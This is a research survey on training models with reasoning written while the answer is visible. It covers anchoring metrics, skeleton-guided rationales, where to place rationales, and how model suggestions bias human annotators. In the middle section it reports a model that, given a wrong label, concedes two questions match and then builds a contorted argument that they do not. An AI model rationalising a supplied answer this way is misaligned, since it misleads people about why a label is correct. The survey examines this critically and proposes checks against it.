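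Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token:

trajectory anchoring = (1 / T) × Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. Suppose that without the answer, the model gives eight possible next tokens equal probability, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If adding the answer narrows these to four equally likely tokens, or 2 bits, that position contributes 1 bit. To save computation, the researchers measured five positions in each piece of reasoning.

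Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

probabilistic anchoring = [log P(A | Q, R) − log P(A | Q)] / [−log P(A | Q)]

Each logarithm is an average over the answer's tokens, and negative scores count as zero. A high score isn't necessarily bad, because good reasons should also make the answer easier to predict.

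### Hiding the answer and outlining the reasoning

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of writing reasoning with the answer in view. One was an ordinary prompt. Another told the model not to reveal or hint at the answer in its explanation, and a harsher version threatened punishment if it did. The fourth, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has two stages:

1. The model sees the question and answer and writes a skeleton, or outline. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer" or "evaluate", and a short description of what to do but not of the result. For example, a step can say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".
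2. The model sees the question, answer and skeleton and writes the full reasoning.

The table gives the scores for reasoning by Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The researchers rescaled each measure so that 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods, so the scores are not percentages.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
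| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Threatened | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the reasoning depend more on the answer from token to token, possibly because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Peng and colleagues compare this effect to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to.

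The evidence for this effect is limited. With Qwen3-8B, the instruction raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier measure by the same team also seemed to show an increase, but the increase disappeared when they recalibrated the measure. They then replaced that measure because it was too sensitive to length and formatting. They haven't yet tested the white-bear explanation, for example by checking whether the instruction increases the model's attention to the answer. The safer conclusion is that telling a model to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning independent of the answer.

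The skeleton reduced all three scores, but the reasoning still depended heavily on the answer. Before rescaling, trajectory anchoring was 31.5 with the ordinary prompt, 22.8 with the skeleton and 2.3 for reasoning written without the answer, so the skeleton closed only about 30% of the gap. In another test, the researchers replaced the visible answer with a different one and regenerated the reasoning. The wording changed by 0.903 with the ordinary prompt and 0.856 with the skeleton, on a scale where 1 means that no content words matched.

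The skeleton prompt also has long instructions, which the other prompts lack, to consider alternatives, name uncertainties and build towards the conclusion gradually. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than from the outline.

A skeleton would offer less protection for a label than for a long response. Peng and colleagues calculate how much information about the answer a skeleton of n steps can carry:

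information ≤ n × log₂ 8 + whatever the step descriptions leak

Each tag can carry up to 3 bits, so ten tags can carry up to 30. That is little compared with a long response, but enough to encode a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic", which takes only 1 bit. For the bus comment, a step such as "weigh how the insult affects other readers" would reveal the label without naming it.

### Effects on the student

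To test the effect on training, Peng and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write reasoning for 100,000 requests with each method. They also tested a distilled version of the skeleton method, which involved first training Qwen3-235B on examples of skeletons and reasoning. The table gives the results for one student, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard contains open-ended requests, MultiChallenge contains longer conversations, GPQA-Diamond tests science, and AIME 2025 tests competition maths.

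| Reasoning used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | Not reported | Not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Threatened | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

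Training on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning more than halved the student's AIME score. The distilled skeleton method recovered 10.9 of the 36.7 points lost, or about three of AIME's 30 problems. The larger Qwen3-32B lost less, falling from 73.3 to 56.7 with the ordinary prompt and to 59.2 with the distilled method. With the distilled method, its GPQA-Diamond score rose slightly, from 64.1 before training to 65.2 after.

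The AIME results don't show whether reasoning written with the answer in view damaged the student, because they include no student trained on answer-blind reasoning. Every version of Qwen3-8B scored lower on AIME after training, and the researchers note that the training data had little comparable maths. Training on general chatbot requests might have lowered the score even if the teacher had never seen the answers.

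The researchers made that comparison only on ArenaHard, with a smaller set of 16,000 items and two different models as teacher and evaluator.

| Reasoning used for training | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer-blind attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three answer-blind attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary prompt, answer visible | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Told to hide the answer | 45.5 | 36.9 |
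| Skeleton, answer visible | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Distilled skeleton, answer visible | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning did worse than a single blind attempt, but only by 1.2 and 2.4 points. Both skeleton methods did better than the blind attempts, even though the teacher could see the answer. How the teacher organised its reasoning seems to have mattered more on this benchmark than whether it saw the answer. The methods also differ in more than their reasoning, because the teacher has to produce its own answer in a blind attempt but starts from a polished one in the others.

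The distilled method's large advantage has several possible causes. Its teacher learned from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, while the other methods in the main experiment used the teacher without extra training. The published training formulas also include the answer among the student's inputs, which doesn't fit the argument that students must learn to reason without it. The evidence for finishing the outline before starting the reasoning is better. When the researchers mixed the two, the student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2.

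Trajectory anchoring doesn't reliably predict how well a student will do, either. The instruction to hide the answer increased anchoring, yet students trained with that instruction scored slightly higher on ArenaHard than those trained with the ordinary prompt. They scored lower on MultiChallenge, as the theory predicts.

Other research gives some support to the idea that reasoning is less useful for training when the model writing it has seen the answer. Lee and colleagues, in the paper cited earlier on how soon answers appear, concluded that such reasoning makes distillation less effective on problems with checkable answers. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) offers a possible reason: models expressed less uncertainty when the prompt contained a correct solution, which the researchers link to worse results after training. Asking the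 models to write a full solution and express as much uncertainty as possible made the reasoning about 65% longer and more than tripled the expressions of uncertainty, but restored only part of the lost behaviour.

### Rationales for ordinary labelling tasks

The experiments by Peng and colleagues involved long responses. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* covers tasks closer to ordinary labelling, such as sentiment, stance and topic classification. The researchers collected 34 Chinese datasets, showed Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo the gold labels, and had it write 252,507 rationales.

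They chose this design after a small test in which two people rated 100 rationales on a scale from 1 to 5. Rationales written with the label shown were rated substantially higher. Part of that improvement came from the scale itself, because one criterion was whether the rationale reflected the text and justified the label. A rationale that argued well for a different label would lose points even if the gold label was debatable.

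The researchers also gave the model a wrong label, telling it that "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" did not match. The model first acknowledged that both questions asked for the same thing. It then argued that some unspecified context might require more precise wording, and concluded that the questions did not match. This is a clear case of post-hoc rationalisation, and it shows that a model given a wrong label can produce a bad argument for it. In response, the researchers checked the labels before generating rationales. Three LLMs voted on each label, and people reviewed a sample of the disagreements.

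They then trained students of several sizes in five ways:

- Label only.
- Rationale, then label.
- Label, then rationale.
- Mixed: some examples teach the label and others the rationale.
- Separate losses: each training batch includes both kinds of example, but labels and rationales count equally.

The table gives average scores on five tasks. In the test, the students trained to write the rationale first did so, and the others gave only the label.

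| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Mixed | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Adding rationales to the training data lowered scores unless the labels had their own loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training normally averages the loss over all tokens. If a rationale has 99 tokens and the label has one, the label accounts for 1% of the average, so the student mostly learns to write rationales. Calculating separate losses for the rationale and the label raises the label's share to half.

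For students with separate losses, the improvement over label-only training shrank from 3.6 points in the smallest model to 0.4 in the largest. It was often larger on tasks the students had not trained on. For example, the smallest model scored 51.0 on stance detection after training on the other tasks with rationales, compared with 44.5 after training on their labels alone. The rationales therefore contained useful information, but students that wrote them before the label did worse than students that gave the label immediately. Even with separate losses, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 88.1 when it reasoned first and 91.8 when it didn't.

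Size also mattered for untrained models. Reasoning first made almost no difference to the smallest ones, but raised the average by 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 at 32 billion. When reasoning led a trained 7-billion-parameter model to a wrong label it would otherwise have avoided, the model had usually misread the text rather than made an error in logic.

Because the teacher saw the gold label in every condition, these results can't show whether answer-blind rationales would have worked better.

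### Filters for signs of a known label

A rationale can also reveal directly that its writer knew the label. The same team's filter for phrases such as "supports the given label" caught about 50 rationales in a dataset of 10,000.

This filter is easy to run and useful, because a student shouldn't learn to refer to a label it won't be given. But more than 0.5% of the rationales may have depended on the label, since the teacher's prompt always included it. The contorted argument about lilies contains none of the filtered phrases and ends with the label the prompt supplied, so it would pass both this filter and a check of the final answer.

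Some developers forbid such phrases in advance. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the gold label and asks for a few sentences that justify it, without "yes", "no", "true", "false" or any synonyms. This keeps the label word out of the rationale, but the rationale is still one-sided because the prompt asks for a case for the given label. Trajectory anchoring was also higher under the instruction to hide the answer, which is another reason for caution.

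A stronger check is to compare rationales written for different labels. A developer could take a sample of items, ask the teacher for one rationale with the gold label in the prompt and another with a different label, and have people judge which is better supported by the text. If they can't tell, the teacher can probably write a plausible rationale for any label, and its rationales give little information about why the gold label is right.

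### Placing the reasons after the label

The mismatch that concerns Peng and colleagues arises when a student has to reason before answering. A student that gives the label first avoids it, because it can stop before writing the rationale.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that rationales can help such students a great deal. Their teacher, Mistral-7B, wrote a rationale for each question, given the correct answer. They trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of commonsense questions. The table gives the students' average accuracy, calculated from the published results.

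| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

Placing the rationale after the label gave better results than placing it before, for every student model on every dataset. Shuffling the rationale's words in that position made little difference, so the students weren't learning from the argument. They seem to have learned which words connect a question to its answer. A few important words from each rationale worked about as well as the whole text, but words chosen only for their similarity in meaning gave almost no benefit. Students trained with shuffled rationales before the label performed very badly, because they had to write nonsense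 and then base their answer on it.

In an example the researchers print, the rationale begins "The answer is B because". Even when such a rationale comes before the label field, the student still chooses the answer first, so the rationale-first condition was partly label-first. This weakens the comparison between the two positions. The teacher also saw the answer throughout, so the experiment tests where to put answer-conditioned rationales but doesn't test whether to use them.

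In the later Chinese study, by contrast, students trained with a rationale after the label did worse than students trained on labels alone. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, the study found that rationales worked better after the label than before it. The two studies used different tasks, students and amounts of training data, which could explain why their results for label-only training disagree.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, lists three possible sources of the benefit: the content of the rationale, its agreement with the label, and the extra length of the text that the student learns to write. Wadhwa and colleagues had tested length by putting meaningless tokens before the label, which helped GPT-2 somewhat but never as much as a real rationale. The newer paper also calls for controls after the label, including a sentence of the same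 length with no content and a reason borrowed from a different item. If a borrowed reason for the same label works equally well, the student isn't learning why a particular item deserves its label.

Any such test also needs a label-only student for comparison. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), a label-only student scored 0.868 on the main test, and the best student trained with rationales scored 0.767. But the label-only student had 8,000 labelled records, while the rationale student had 2,400 labels and 778 rationales, each used twice. A student trained on rationales without the separate labels scored 0.375, although it also had much less data.

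None of these experiments varies both whether the teacher is given the answer and whether the rationale comes before or after the label. An experiment that did would need four students, one for each combination, and a fifth trained on the same labels without rationales. All five would have to be trained on the same items, including those the teacher gets wrong when it isn't given the answer, because dropping those items from only some of the training sets would make the comparison unfair.

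## Studies of people who see the model's reasons without its label

Faults in LLM-written labels and rationales do less harm if people catch them before anyone trains a model on the data. Many developers have people check the labels, usually by showing a reviewer each item with the model's label beside it. Seeing the label can sway the reviewer, much as seeing answers swayed the models in the earlier experiments. Showing the reviewer the model's reasons but not its label might prevent this, unless the reasons reveal the label.

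### How far suggested labels move people

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the problem in a preregistered experiment with 350 crowdworkers and 7,000 annotations. Most workers labelled quotations from conversations in New York City about community support and COVID-19 vaccines. They could choose any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", or none. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

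One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, either as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per quotation on average, while the others took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

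They also adopted most of the suggestions. The majority vote of unaided workers matched 40% of GPT-4's labels, while the majority votes of workers who had seen those labels matched 81–87%. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the whole gain came from a change in the human labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way when other workers saw its suggestions.

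The suggestions could also change what a social scientist concludes from the data. A majority of the people working without suggestions applied "Basing decisions on data", one of the reasons for getting vaccinated, to 4 quotations, while a majority of those who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

The unaided labels may have been wrong. Agreement among unaided workers was low to medium, and someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind. The experiment had no expert labels for comparison, so it shows that people's labels moved towards GPT-4's but not whether they got worse. Higher agreement among the workers wouldn't show this either, because giving several people the same suggestions automatically raises their agreement, as Schroeder and colleagues point out.

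The finding on time may not hold everywhere. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked an LLM's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's choices. Labelling without them took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers kept the labels visible for the next 160 texts. With two annotators and so few texts, the small drop is weak evidence that the labels had no influence. The annotators may also have saved some of the time by reading less carefully when they could see the labels.

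### When rejecting a label takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which conditions make reviewers miss a model's errors. They showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things:

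- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Participants were tested on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The extra work of supplying a correction made participants reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Participants who had to supply a correction were 68% accurate, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for age, sex and other factors.

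A labelling interface can create the same imbalance by asking reviewers for a reason only when they overrule the model. Asking for a reason whether they accept or overrule the model's label would remove the imbalance. As another remedy, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and a different group correct them.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Human review may therefore be weakest on items that depend on a careful reading of the guideline. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, although fewer than half the participants answered the attitude survey. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the study can't show how accurate they would have been without one.

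### ReasonScaffold

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *ReasonScaffold*, tested what happens when annotators see a model's reasons but not its label. Four annotators worked on 500 utterances from conversations. In one task they marked the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and in the other they decided whether the speaker was expressing an opinion. The procedure had three steps:

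1. The annotators labelled every utterance alone, without knowing that a second round would follow.
2. An LLM wrote examples of each label and a step-by-step analysis of each utterance, pointing out cues such as hedging or indirect complaints.
3. The annotators read this material, with the model's label withheld, and could revise their own labels. The instructions told them to do so only if the reasoning revealed a cue they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

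The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. They also calculated the share of labels that were revised, which they call the Annotator Effort Proxy. It doesn't measure effort, and they did not record how long the second round took.

| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning helped annotators resolve a few ambiguous cases without changing their labels widely. But so few revisions can produce such large increases only if the data were very lopsided. Kappa is

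kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two annotators, each item has two labels, and revising one of them can resolve at most one disagreement. The share of items in dispute can therefore fall by at most twice the revision rate, or 1.48 percentage points for sentiment. The limit is the same for the average pair among four annotators. If the three sentiment labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 1/3, and the rise in kappa would require a fall in disagreement of

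(0.98 − 0.76) × (1 − 1/3) = 0.147

That is 14.7 points, about ten times the limit. Assuming the mix of labels stayed roughly the same between rounds, the figures are consistent only if chance agreement was at least 0.93, which means a single label covered about 96% of the utterances. The paper does not report how common each label was. If the data were that lopsided, a typical pair of annotators disagreed on no more than about 8 of the 500 utterances at first, and the rise to 0.98 depends on those few cases. Otherwise, at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

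### Better labels or shared anchoring

Even a reliable increase in agreement could have two causes. Some annotators may have noticed real cues in the reasoning that they had missed, or the reasoning may have led everyone to the model's answer, right or wrong, since they all read the same text. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compared annotators with one another, not with gold labels.

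A rationale can reveal the model's label without naming it, as in the *READER* test, so withholding the label may not hide it. An annotator who reads that "genius" mocks the other passenger, and that "another" extends the insult to everyone who agrees with them, can infer that the model chose "toxic".

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava give two reasons to doubt that anchoring explains their results: annotators revised few labels, and the revisions went in both directions, such as negative to positive and positive to negative. The second reason is weak because anchoring would also produce revisions in both directions if the model's reasoning implied "positive" for some utterances and "negative" for others. A better test would be whether the revised labels moved closer to the model's hidden labels. The researchers compared the model's label probabilities with the annotators' consensus but did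 not report a comparison for each round.

The low revision rate is also hard to interpret. The instructions discouraged changes, and people who have already chosen a label may defend it, as Nickerson's account of confirmation bias would predict. Having people label on their own first protects them from the model's influence, but it can also make them slow to accept a good argument. Some revisions may have had nothing to do with the reasoning, because people can fix careless mistakes when they look again, and the study had no comparison group that looked again without seeing the reasoning.

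An experiment could separate these effects by adding that group and another that reads reasoning written for a different label. If annotators followed the misleading reasoning as readily as the genuine kind, the gain in agreement would come mostly from anchoring. If they rejected it and moved closer to expert labels only when the reasoning was sound, hiding the label would have worked as intended.

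The form of the reasons probably matters too. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence that explanations can help people reject an AI's mistakes when the explanations make its answer easier to check. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people may accept the answer without checking. The participants could see the AI's prediction, so the finding may not apply when the label is hidden. It still favours short notes that quote the item, which a reviewer can check quickly, over long arguments.

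### Experts who explain disputed cases

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the September 2026 codebook study described earlier, the experts who labelled disputed cases saw neither the models' labels nor their reasons. The study labelled what tutors do in maths lessons, using 29 labels plus "none". Two experienced maths educators tried three ways of improving an early codebook, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned their answers or explanations into revised instructions. Six LLMs then used each codebook to label 4,032 utterances whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

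| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy of the LLMs' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not revised | None | 53.4% |
| By an LLM alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited an LLM's proposed revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered an LLM's questions about disputed labels | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances and gave reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
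| Experts developed it over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

The ranges cover different ways of using the experts' input. Results barely improved when experts edited the LLM's proposals, but when they labelled and explained cases independently, the results were better than even those from the codebook that took six months of work. Anchoring on the LLM's proposals would explain this difference, but the study doesn't establish that it was the cause.

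The three methods differed in more than what the experts could see. Editing took less than a third of the time, and the experts always did it first. It covered 12 labels, while the explanations led to changes in 24. The researchers never ran the labelling task with the models' labels visible, so the effect of hiding them is unknown. Both experts had spent six months on the project before the experiment and had labelled the test utterances during that time, so newcomers might not write such useful reasons.

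### Requiring reasons from human annotators

Researchers were asking people to justify their labels well before LLMs did the labelling. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a judgement, while others also had to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five workers judged each of 700 pages under each set of instructions.

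Requiring an excerpt raised the accuracy of a single judgement against expert labels from 65% to 80%, and raised agreement from 0.61 to 0.79. The researchers obtained these gains without using the excerpts. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) suggests that having to give a reason makes people think more carefully. Requiring a reason also removes the temptation to click at random, since finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. LLMs don't click at random to save effort, so that part of the benefit may not apply to them. The experiment also compared labelling with and without reasons, but did not compare giving the reason first with giving the label first. Workers could settle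 on a judgement and then look for a sentence to support it.

In another version, McDonnell and colleagues showed reviewers a first worker's judgement and excerpt, and asked them to agree or disagree and explain why. The combined judgements of four reviewers per page were 96% accurate, compared with 92% for five workers who judged independently and gave excerpts. The reviews corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. So seeing someone else's label and reasons doesn't always make reviewers less accurate. These reviewers could read the page themselves, had to explain their decision whether or not they agreed, and knew the first judgement came from a person rather than an AI.
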